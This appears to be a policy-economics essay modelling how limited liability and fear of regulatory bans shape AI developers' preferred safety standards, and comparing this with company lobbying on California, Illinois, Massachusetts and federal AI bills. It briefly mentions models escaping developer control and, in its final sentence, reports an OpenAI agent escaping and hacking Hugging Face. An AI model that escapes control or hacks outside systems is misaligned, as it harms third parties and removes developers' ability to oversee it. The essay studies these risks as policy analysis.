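Moving from no standard to the light one costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than $25 billion in an accident. Moving from light to medium is worthwhile if the loss is more than about $67 billion, and moving from medium to strict if it is more than $250 billion. These thresholds apply to both the firm and society.

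The firm again has $20 billion in assets and a continuation value of $80 billion. Its users would lose $200 billion from a ban, and the ban would prevent no future harm. The next table compares three kinds of accident, with the loss that leads to each choice in brackets, in billions of dollars:

| Accident | Firm, no ban | Firm, certain ban | First best | Constrained optimum, certain ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
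| $500 billion of harm, firm fully liable | Medium (100) | Medium (100) | Strict (500) | Strict (780) |
| $500 billion of harm, firm liable for 2% | None (10) | Medium (90) | Strict (500) | Strict (780) |
| $10 billion of harm, firm fully liable | None (10) | Medium (90) | None (10) | Strict (290) |

If the firm is fully liable for $500 billion of harm, the damages would already use up its entire value. It wants the medium standard with or without the risk of a ban, while society needs the strict one.

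If the firm is liable for only 2 percent of the same harm, it would owe $10 billion, which it could easily pay. Liability is weak in this case because the courts would make the firm pay too little. Without a ban, the firm would want no standard. If a ban is certain, its loss rises to $90 billion and it wants the medium standard. The ban offsets most of the effect of weak liability, but the firm still wants a standard one step weaker than society needs.

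If an accident would do only $10 billion of harm and the firm would pay for all of it, limited liability plays no part. If regulators did not overreact, having no standard would be best for both the firm and society. Fear of a ban makes the firm want the medium standard, two steps stricter than this first best. But if regulators would in fact ban the product, the strict standard would be best for society, because an accident would then cost users $200 billion.

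### Bans that come from the rule itself

So far, a stricter standard has always made a ban less likely, because only accidents led to bans. But a new rule can also give regulators the power to block useful products before anything goes wrong.

A regulator may use such a power too freely even if it knows as much as the developer. Malladi (2020) argues in *Judged in Hindsight* that a regulator that expects others to judge its decisions with the benefit of hindsight will limit or delay approvals, even when it isn't waiting for new information. Figueroa and colleagues note that the power to ban a product without proof of harm can also tempt a regulator to skip the investigation. They give the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners as an example of too much caution, since other countries found little evidence of harm. But they point out that the United States avoided severe harm by keeping thalidomide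 off the market.

A developer may abandon a product that no regulator has refused if it decides that the tests are not worth paying for. Henry and colleagues found that when a product would bring large benefits to people other than the firm, a regulator should approve it more leniently than would otherwise be best. Stricter approval would discourage the firm from doing the tests, and the public would lose those benefits.

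Approval may not end the risk of a ban either. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) consider activities that are costly to undo and whose effects on others become clear only once the activity has begun. They work out when a regulator should commit not to re-evaluate such an activity. Without such a commitment, a regulator could ban an approved model after the developer has paid to launch it.

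Suppose the firm is again fully liable for $500 billion of harm, regulators would not ban its product after an accident, and each standard carries its own risk of a ban. The totals below add the cost of the standard, the expected loss from an accident and the expected loss from a rule-triggered ban:

| Standard | Chance of an accident | Chance of a rule-triggered ban | Firm's total | Society's total |
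|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | $10.0 billion | $50.0 billion |
| Light | 6% | 2% | $8.6 billion | $36.6 billion |
| Medium | 3% | 4% | $9.2 billion | $29.2 billion |
| Strict | 1% | 10% | $17.0 billion | $41.0 billion |

The firm's preferred standard falls from medium to light, and the best standard for society (the constrained optimum) falls from strict to medium. The totals ignore that a banned product can't cause an accident, but including this would change each total by less than $1 billion and would not affect either choice. The fear of a ban compounds the effect of limited liability, because the firm is now two steps below the first best, which is still the strict standard, instead of one. The firm is still one step below the constrained optimum, because the public also has a reason to fear the new power.

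A single law can create both effects. Let Δp be the amount by which a stricter standard reduces the chance of an accident, and Δq the amount by which it increases the chance of a rule-triggered ban. The risk of a ban gives the firm a net reason to want the stricter standard only if

Δp × b × (V − T) > Δq × V

If the firm can pay all the damages from its assets, T is zero and the condition becomes Δp × b > Δq, which means the stricter standard has to prevent more bans than it causes.

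In the example, the light standard cuts the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of a rule-triggered ban by 2. It therefore reduces the total risk of a ban if more than half of accidents would lead to one. Moving from the medium to the strict standard cuts the chance of an accident by 2 points but raises the chance of a rule-triggered ban by 6, so it increases the total risk even if every accident would lead to a ban.

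In the earlier example, the firm liable for only 2 percent of a $500 billion harm wanted no standard when there was no risk of a ban, and the medium standard when an accident was certain to lead to one. If the standards also carry the risks of a rule-triggered ban shown in the table, the firm wants the light standard. Together, the two kinds of ban still offset some of the effect of weak liability, but less than backlash alone would. If only half of accidents led to a ban, the firm would again want no standard.

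If a firm expects damages to take everything, however, V − T is zero, and a ban after the accident adds nothing to its losses. The firm then has only the regulator's new powers to fear, so any chance of a rule-triggered ban makes it want a weaker standard. For the worst disasters, the risk of a ban can therefore offset the firm's weak incentives only if victims would struggle to make it pay.

### How likely and how complete a ban would be

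In the example, an accident was certain to lead to a permanent ban, but a developer might reasonably doubt that. The firm liable for 2 percent of the harm wants the light standard only if it thinks the chance of a ban after an accident is at least 19 percent, and the medium standard only if it thinks the chance is at least 71 percent. These thresholds leave out any risk of a rule-triggered ban. A developer that supplies the armed forces with essential models might put the chance below 19 percent, and it would then want no standard.

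A temporary ban has less effect. At the discount rate used earlier, a one-year ban would raise the firm's loss from $10 billion to less than $18 billion, not enough for the firm to want any standard. A five-year ban would raise the loss to about $41 billion, enough for the firm to want the light standard but not the medium one.

A developer can often shorten a ban by retraining its model or blocking certain uses. Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that are hard to change once their harm is known, such as asbestos and tobacco. So their results apply best to AI disasters that reveal a danger nobody knows how to remove.

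The chance of a ban probably rises with the size of the accident. A small accident might lead only to a fine, while one that caused a pandemic would probably bring a much harsher response. But larger accidents also bring larger damages, which leave the owners with less to lose from a ban. If courts work well, fear of a ban should therefore matter most for mid-sized accidents, which are serious enough to provoke a ban but don't lead to lawsuits that bankrupt the firm. If courts work badly, fear of a ban could also matter a lot for the worst disasters.

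Another exception arises when the outcome of a lawsuit is uncertain. Suppose a $500 billion accident would bankrupt the firm if the victims won in court, but their chance of winning is only 50 percent. Without a ban, the owners' expected loss is $50 billion, so they want the light standard. If a ban were certain to follow the accident, their expected loss would rise to $90 billion, because regulators can close the market whether or not the victims win. The owners would then want the medium standard. A ban therefore adds to the owners' expected loss unless they are already almost sure that they would lose everything in court.

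### Short-sighted managers and failing firms

A company's owners bear the loss from a ban, but its managers choose its safety measures and its position on new laws. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* quotes the researcher John Downer, who argues that organizations struggle to prevent very rare accidents because managers stay in their jobs for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter.

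Suppose the risk of an accident is spread evenly over ten years, and a manager who expects to leave after three ignores anything that happens later. If an accident would cause the firm to lose $90 billion, the manager counts only 30 percent of that loss, or $27 billion. The owners would want the medium standard, but the manager would want the light one. A manager who expected to leave after two years would want no standard. Giving managers shares that they cannot sell for a long time would reduce this problem, provided that a disaster after they left would lower the share price.

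Limited liability can also affect people inside the company. An employee whose mistake causes a $10 billion loss might lose a job and some savings, but could never repay the company. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) studies a firm in which one person hires another to prevent accidents, and either may be unable to pay the full penalty. A ban on the company's product does not solve this problem, because it mainly punishes the owners.

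A company that is already failing also has less to fear from a ban. If the firm's continuation value were $10 billion instead of $80 billion, the certainty of a ban would raise its loss only from $10 billion to $20 billion, and it would still want no standard. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) followed roughly 350 American firms that had permits to release pollutants into public waterways and went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, the rate at which they exceeded their permitted limits rose by 50 percent. After they filed, it fell back to its earlier level.

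The rise fits the idea that owners with little left to lose take less care. But a firm that is running out of cash may also be unable to afford maintenance, even if its owners want to protect its future. The finding is about the care firms take to prevent ordinary pollution, so it doesn't show which rules they would support or how they handle the risk of rare disasters. It still suggests that the threat of a ban will work better on a financially healthy company than on a desperate one.

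An AI startup may be worth a great deal if its next model succeeds and almost nothing if the model fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that Evans and Gilpatric recognize that their model of firms' desire to survive may not describe such companies well, because it assumes that profits cluster around a single most likely level. When there are two likely outcomes, giving a firm more assets can make it more careful at some asset levels and less careful at others.

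### Rivals that the rule does not cover

A race between developers affects how much care they take more than it affects the standard they prefer, provided that the standard covers all of them. Figueroa and colleagues give an example in which a firm with no competitors spends 47.5 percent of its resources on investigating harm. Two firms competing for the whole market each spend about 31 percent if luck plays a large part in deciding the winner, and nothing if luck plays a small part. Each cuts back for fear that the other will win, and a law that made both investigate would remove that fear.

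However, an American law might not bind developers in China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal think tank LawAI, argues that if only American developers slowed down, Chinese models would catch up and eventually overtake theirs, and the risk would come from those models instead.

Foreign competition changes the example in three ways. A standard costs the firm more, because it loses sales to foreign rivals while it completes its tests. If this doubled the cost of every standard, a firm that would lose $90 billion in an accident would want the light standard instead of the medium one. A standard prevents fewer accidents, because it doesn't cover foreign models. And an accident abroad might lead to a ban at home, whatever domestic firms had done.

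The last problem resembles one that *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* identifies in professional firms, whose members are both part-owners and potential wrongdoers. If a criminal conviction would destroy the firm, each member has a reason to obey the law. But a member who expects others to break the law has less to gain from obeying it, because their crimes may destroy the firm anyway.

Suppose the firm liable for 2 percent of a $500 billion harm sees a 40 percent chance that a foreign model will cause a disaster that gets the firm's products banned, however careful the firm is. Its own care can then protect only 60 percent of its continuation value, or $48 billion. Its loss from its own accident falls from $90 billion to $58 billion, so it wants the light standard instead of the medium one. The same logic applies when the disaster could come from domestic developers that a law exempts, such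 as small companies or those that let anyone download their models.

### Founders with other goals and beliefs

Some founders care about the people their products might harm. The firm in the example is liable for 2 percent of a $500 billion harm and would never have to pay the other $490 billion. If its founders treated each dollar of that harm as a 10-cent loss to themselves, they would want the light standard without a ban and the medium standard if a ban were certain. They would want the strict standard only if they valued the harm at about 49 cents on the dollar without a ban, or about 33 cents with a certain ban. In this example, concern for others and fear of a ban can partly substitute for each other.

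Being a potential victim is not enough to give a founder this much concern. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that an AI developer suffers from its product's harm to society just as every household does. They still find that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risk in the way that is best for society. The developer bears only its own share of the harm but profits from everyone who buys the product.

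Founders may also disagree with regulators about how dangerous their products are. Guerreiro and colleagues point to two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, who has serious concerns about AI's effects on society, and Yann LeCun, who thinks its benefits far outweigh its risks. If the firm's founders believed accidents were half as likely as they really are, they would see half as much benefit in each standard. With $90 billion to lose, they would want the light standard instead of the medium one, even if they were sure an accident would lead to a ban.

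Competition may favour founders who make this mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares the AI race to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value. The developer most willing to build powerful AI agents quickly is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risks. Developers would soon learn from experience if they had misjudged the risk of common accidents, but not of rare catastrophes.

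A founder might instead value staying in the race far more than investors do, perhaps because they believe the first company to build superhuman AI will shape the future. Suppose the founder of the firm liable for 2 percent of the harm values its survival at $800 billion instead of $80 billion. If an accident were certain to lead to a ban and nothing else could, the founder would want the strict standard. If only new regulatory powers could lead to a ban, the founder would want no standard. With both risks at the levels used earlier, the founder would want the medium standard, which is one step stricter than the firm's ordinary owners would want. The more founders value survival, the more the source of a possible ban affects which standard they want, so two founders who value survival equally could take opposite sides on a law if they expect a ban to come from different sources.

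## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

A firm that fears both kinds of ban should want rules that prevent accidents but give officials little power to block its products. Like any firm, it would also prefer to owe less in damages after an accident. AI companies have taken positions on enough bills for us to compare those positions with these predictions, though a company's public stance may differ from the standard it prefers.

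### California's two safety bills

California's legislature passed its first bill on AI catastrophes, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. An early version would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue over a poor plan before anyone had suffered harm. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove both provisions and rely on penalties after a catastrophe, arguing that safety research was too young for officials to prescribe the right methods. Lawmakers made several of the changes it wanted, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed it.

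Anthropic's request fits the theory because it would have replaced early intervention by a regulator, which developers have good reason to fear, with liability for catastrophes, which they might never pay in full. But a company that sincerely doubted whether a new agency could tell good safety plans from bad ones would have asked for the same thing.

A year later, according to KQED, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill's successor, SB 53. Newsom signed that bill, which makes the biggest developers publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It neither lets the state block a model nor protects developers from lawsuits. It might even help victims who sue, because they could point out that a developer had broken its own published protocol.

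In its endorsement, Anthropic said the question was whether governance would develop "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". This sounds like a fear of backlash, though a company worried only about public safety could have said the same thing.

### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI took its clearest position on liability in Illinois, on SB 3444, a bill introduced in February 2026. According to the synopsis on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms", such as mass deaths or injuries caused by an AI model, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or use an alternative such as agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements.

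Victims would have lost the ordinary negligence claim. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove.

In the previous section's worked example, the firm that was fully liable for $500 billion of harm stood to lose $100 billion, so it wanted the medium standard with or without a ban. If a law removed its liability, an accident without a ban would cost it nothing, and it would want no standard. A permanent ban would still cost it $80 billion in future profits, so it would want the light standard if it thought the chance of a ban after an accident was at least 31 percent, and the medium standard only if that chance was at least 83 percent.

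*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Wired report that OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land noted that the company had previously focused mostly on resisting restrictive bills. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors relying heavily on liability, told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for "a very weak requirement".

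OpenAI's concern about access has some basis, since lawsuits drove DuPont and others to stop supplying materials for medical implants. But that is a better argument for protecting developers who take great care than those who publish two documents.

OpenAI's support for the shield also suggests that it expects lawsuits to cost it money, since protection is worth less to a company that could not pay the damages. The shield would presumably have helped OpenAI most with the smaller critical harms, for which it could pay damages. Liability for those harms would therefore give it good reason to prevent them.

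In May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee. Lawmakers also had a rival bill, SB 3261, but in July Illinois enacted a third bill on advanced AI, SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to Capitol News Illinois.

SB 315 requires the leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, starting in 2028, to have outside auditors check every year that the developers are following them. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.001 percent of the value of a $300 billion company, so the penalties alone give such a company little reason to change. A bad audit might worry it more if victims could use the audit in court.

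Other technology companies were less willing to accept audits. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York dropped a similar requirement from its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. OpenAI's support for SB 315 therefore went beyond what much of its industry wanted, though the law would cost it little.

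### More frequent evaluations in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate proposed that big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. These evaluators would have to judge the danger itself, whereas an Illinois auditor only has to check whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that a Massachusetts bill divided the leading developers. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said that it "raises the bar on AI safety". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI wrote to lawmakers suggesting a requirement like the one in Illinois. The bill was then before a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers'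 versions.

OpenAI already has to prepare for the Illinois audits, so a matching law in Massachusetts would add little to its costs. Its letters therefore don't show how strict a rule it would accept if one rule covered the whole country.

Anthropic supports the bill even though it sets a more demanding schedule than Anthropic's own proposal to Congress, which calls for a risk report at least every six months. Cost alone does not easily explain this support. The company may expect evaluations to cost it less than they cost its rivals, or it may see a rival's accident as a serious threat to its own business or to the public.

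Anthropic is more cautious about letting states block models. It thinks only the federal government should have that power, though Fernandez has called this an evolving conversation. The theory predicts that a company that feared both accidents and overreach would want roughly this combination of frequent testing and few officials who can stop a release.

### Federal power to block a model

Three federal proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, set out a range of options for lawmakers. The company later gave some congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's terms. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate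 bill. They had not released a text in September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized what Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others.

| | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could block a model | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked | The government, though the company could challenge it in court |
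| Grounds | Missing or poor evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The government judges the model unsafe |
| Outside evaluators | Published standards and possibly licences | No licences; evaluators certify themselves | Negotiators disagree about who should run the tests |
| Liability | Following the rules gives no protection from lawsuits | State common law on liability survives | A new duty of care |
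| State AI laws | Overridden narrowly, and only by a rigorous federal law | Many laws on advanced AI overridden | Overridden |

The framework would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Small rivals would therefore avoid its costs. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies it would cover.

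Penalties would grow with a company's global revenue, so they would hurt diversified companies most. A penalty of 1 percent of revenue would be $4 billion for a company with $400 billion in sales and $200 million for one with $20 billion.

The framework also rejects any immunity for companies that follow the rules, whereas OpenAI supported such immunity in Illinois. This counts against the idea that Anthropic mainly wants protection from lawsuits. But a company that could not pay for the worst disasters gives up less by remaining liable for them.

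### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The draft bill was weaker than the framework in several ways, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. Under the framework, an agency could seek to halt further releases solely because a developer had skipped a required evaluation. The draft allowed a block only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed an imminent risk of severe harm. A model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster does $5 billion of expected harm a year, but a court might not call that risk imminent.

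The framework had also warned that developers might seek out lenient evaluators, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign them at random. The draft let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and which also overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier version would have overridden them for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the FRONTIER Act much stronger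 than Anthropic's draft, partly because it sets requirements for evaluators. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, escaped models and AI systems that automate AI research.

Hashim also writes that blocking a model would be hard under Anthropic's draft. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The draft would therefore require the court to weigh lost profits and consumer surplus, but not harm to outsiders. The court would still take some account of that harm, because the Commerce Department would already have had to show an imminent risk.

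A rule like this could restrain a regulator that bans models too readily, but it could also make bans too rare, especially since the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

After the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive, the company took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. It later argued that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent process. Hashim and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both describe a company that fears a rule-triggered ban. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted and that wanted to protect itself. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic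 than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted the framework written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants in law. He said the harm thresholds came from California law. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, it would not have prevented a repeat of the directive that took Anthropic's models offline, which makes self-protection a less complete explanation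 of the draft.

Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes in how the company had handled the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. The draft may therefore not reflect what the company's leaders wanted, but it shows what its lobbyists were willing to offer Congress.

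### Whether to block first or go to court first

Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it in court, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. The Senate draft seems closer to this than Anthropic's draft, because under the Senate draft the company would have to challenge the government's decision.

An example shows why a developer and the public might disagree about the order. Suppose a court takes two months to rule, and in that time a model would earn its developer $2 billion and give its users $5 billion of consumer surplus. If the model is dangerous, it has a 4 percent chance of causing an accident before the ruling. As in one of the earlier cases, the accident would lead to a ban and cost society $780 billion, including $90 billion for the developer.

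Blocking the model before the court rules costs society $7 billion. If the model is dangerous, the block avoids about $31 billion of expected losses, so blocking first is worthwhile if at least 22 percent of the models the agency wants to block are dangerous. The developer would give up $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $3.6 billion, so it would support blocking first only if the agency were right at least 56 percent of the time. If the agency were right 40 percent of the time, the public would be better off with blocking first, but the developer would want the court to rule first.

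The duty of care in the Senate draft would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty could strengthen liability if victims could sue for a breach, or weaken liability if the duty replaced stronger state law.

Anthropic's part in the Senate talks is also unclear. Punchbowl reported, according to Newsquawk, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal between the three senators on hold. This would show that the company had influence, but not whether it wanted a stronger or weaker bill. By September, according to Semafor, AI developers and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on the unreleased text. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, which could make the Senate draft more attractive to a developer that would otherwise oppose it.

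### Other explanations for what companies want

Limited liability and the fear of bans can explain much of this record. OpenAI supported a shield from lawsuits, while Anthropic repeatedly favoured testing and disclosure but tried to limit officials' power to block models. But the theory could explain almost any position, because a company may support a bill for fear of backlash or oppose it for fear of overreach. A company's position therefore cannot confirm the theory without separate evidence of what the company expects.

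Some of these positions may come from sincere concern about catastrophe. Anthropic proposed rules that it would have to follow, rejected immunity, and supported more frequent evaluations than its own framework required. Sincere people can also want weaker rules. An OpenAI executive who believes that AI will save many lives might think that lawsuits would do more harm than good by keeping it from people. Someone at Anthropic might fear both a catastrophe and a government that uses safety powers to punish companies it dislikes.

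Advantage over rivals is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because rules that cover only the largest developers do not raise small competitors' costs and may even help them. Such rules could still favour one large developer over another. If Anthropic already does most of the testing that the Massachusetts bill would require, complying would cost Google and OpenAI more, which could explain both Anthropic's support and their opposition. Testing this explanation would require knowing how much each company would have to spend to comply.

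OpenAI's record is particularly consistent with a dislike of differing state laws. It wanted federal rules instead of SB 1047 in 2024, and later asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Anthropic has supported several state bills and, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a rigorous federal law. But Anthropic's own draft bill would have overridden many state rules. Cimino said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any law that does not limit regulation, so Anthropic may have thought its bill could not pass otherwise. President Trump has also urged Congress to override state AI rules.

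Anthropic's public framework may have been stricter than its confidential draft for public relations reasons. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to support bills that were likely to pass, unless they placed little burden on it. SB 53 mostly wrote into law what the leading developers already did, so it added little burden. The Massachusetts bill would require more, so Anthropic's support for it is better evidence of what the company wants.

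### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several motives probably operate at once, but each implies something different about how a company would react if lawmakers changed a bill:

| Main motive | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Fear of overreach | Accept a testing rule, but oppose the same rule if an agency could use the results to block a model |
| Limited liability | Object more to setting aside money for a huge disaster than to being liable for one |
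| Concern about catastrophe | Support costly rules against harms that would never lead to a lawsuit or a ban |
| Advantage over rivals | Lose interest if the government paid for its rivals' testing |
| Dislike of differing laws | Accept a strict national rule but oppose milder state ones |
| Public relations | Ask for weaker rules in private than in public, especially when a bill is likely to pass |

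SB 1047 comes closest to a test of the first prediction. Anthropic became more favourable to the bill after lawmakers dropped the proposed new agency and limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred. But lawmakers changed other parts of the bill at the same time, so the reduction in officials' power may not be why Anthropic's view changed.

The most useful missing evidence is what companies ask for in private. Anthropic's draft became public only because someone leaked it, and no equivalent from OpenAI or Google is available. Comparing Anthropic's private draft with its rivals' public statements would be unfair to Anthropic, because the rivals' private requests could be even weaker. The comments developers have sent to Senate staff would allow a better comparison, since they all concern the same text.

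What companies tell investors could also help explain their lobbying. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a US company must file before selling shares to the public. Securities law penalizes false or misleading statements in it, so a company has more reason to be accurate there than in a speech. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, because leaving one out is more dangerous than including it, so a warning about lawsuits or new regulation would not show that either drives a company's lobbying. It would be more revealing to know how much insurance the company holds against a catastrophe and how much revenue it would expect to lose if a government blocked its best model.

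## Policies that would bring firms' preferences closer to the public interest

A policy can bring a firm's preferred standard closer to the one the public needs by holding the firm responsible for more of the harm its products might cause, or by making unwarranted bans less likely. These aims can conflict, because fear of a ban after an accident sometimes makes a firm cautious when liability does not. If a policy only removed that fear, a firm that could not pay full damages might want weaker rules than before.

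### Using liability and regulation together

In Shavell's model, society generally gains from using both liability and regulation. Each firm in the model knows how much harm an accident would do, but the regulator knows only how common each level of harm is among firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

In his numerical example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The best standard depends on how well liability works:

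| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best standard (spending on care) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | $86.12 |
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

Without lawsuits, a standard of $86.12 is too high for the safest firms and too low for the most dangerous. When liability works well, the dangerous firms spend more than $70 anyway, so the regulator can choose a standard that suits the safest firms. But no firm would exceed the standard when liability is weak, so the regulator has to keep the standard high.

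A developer that could cause harm many times greater than its assets is like the firms in the last row. Liability is therefore a good reason to relax rules against ordinary harms, such as leaks of customer data, but not rules against catastrophes. Where lighter rules are safe, they also give officials fewer grounds for blocking useful products.

In Shavell's model, firms that meet the standard can still be sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer favour protecting firms from lawsuits over some activities that benefit society more than they benefit the firm. This could keep useful products on the market, but a firm with full protection would have no financial reason to fix a danger that the regulator had missed.

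### Taxing harm

A government could also tax developers for the harm they do to outsiders. Guerreiro and colleagues compare a tax on actual harm with a tax on the harm the regulator expects.

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to users, all of which its developer would collect as revenue, and has a 10 percent chance of doing $150 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $15 billion, so society would be better off without the model. A developer that had to pay a tax equal to the harm done wouldn't release it. But if the tax can't exceed the developer's revenue, which is how Guerreiro and colleagues represent limited liability, the developer expects to pay only 10 percent of $10 billion, or $1 billion, so it releases the model.

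Optimism causes the same problem even if the developer can pay in full. A developer that thinks the chance of harm is 1 percent expects a tax of $1.5 billion and releases the model.

A tax on expected harm works better here because the regulator collects it in advance and uses its own estimate. The regulator would charge $15 billion and collect all $10 billion of the developer's revenue, so the developer would gain nothing from a release. The harder problem is how widely the developer should test the model first.

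Suppose 100 million people might use a model, and each person who tests it causes an expected net loss of $50, mostly through harm to others. If the test produces useful information, society gains an average of $10 per potential user, because it can release the model if the results are good and withdraw it if they are bad. The chance of getting useful information is the square root of the share of potential users who take part. The best test then involves 1 million people. It has a 10 percent chance of producing information worth $1 billion, which is an expected gain of $100 million, and an expected loss of $50 million from the testing itself.

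An optimistic developer expects good news, so it might value the information at $20 per potential user. Even if a tax made it bear the full $50 cost of each tester, it would choose a test with 4 million people. By society's estimate, that test costs $200 million and has an expected gain of $200 million, so the extra testing eliminates the entire net benefit.

The regulator could raise the tax to correct for the developer's optimism, but it would need to know how optimistic the developer was. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

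### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend an approval system. The regulator first decides whether a developer can release a model to everyone or only to a limited number of testers. After a limited test, the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

In the example, the regulator would allow 1 million testers. The developer wants 4 million, so it fills all 1 million places, and the regulator doesn't have to find out what the developer believes. The policy also works under limited liability, because it doesn't rely on the developer paying for anything.

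The paper's results have changed between versions. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how innovative to make its model and found that approval did not reach the best outcome for society. Developers could have reason to build models that were too risky. A regulator could threaten to reject any model that went beyond the ideal level, but developers would not believe the threat, because the regulator would want to approve a useful model once it was built.

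By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had dropped the choice of innovation from their model, and they concluded that two-stage approval does reach the best outcome. They kept this conclusion in the May 2026 version but were less favourable to taxes. In the 2024 version, they had found that a tax on expected harm works under limited liability if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. In the 2026 version, such a tax can lead to tests that are too large, because the tax on each extra tester is capped at the revenue from that tester, even when adding the tester causes more harm than that.

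The 2024 result about innovation still matters for AI because the leading developers choose how far to push their models' abilities. Approval before release also does little about accidents during development, such as the escape of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face.

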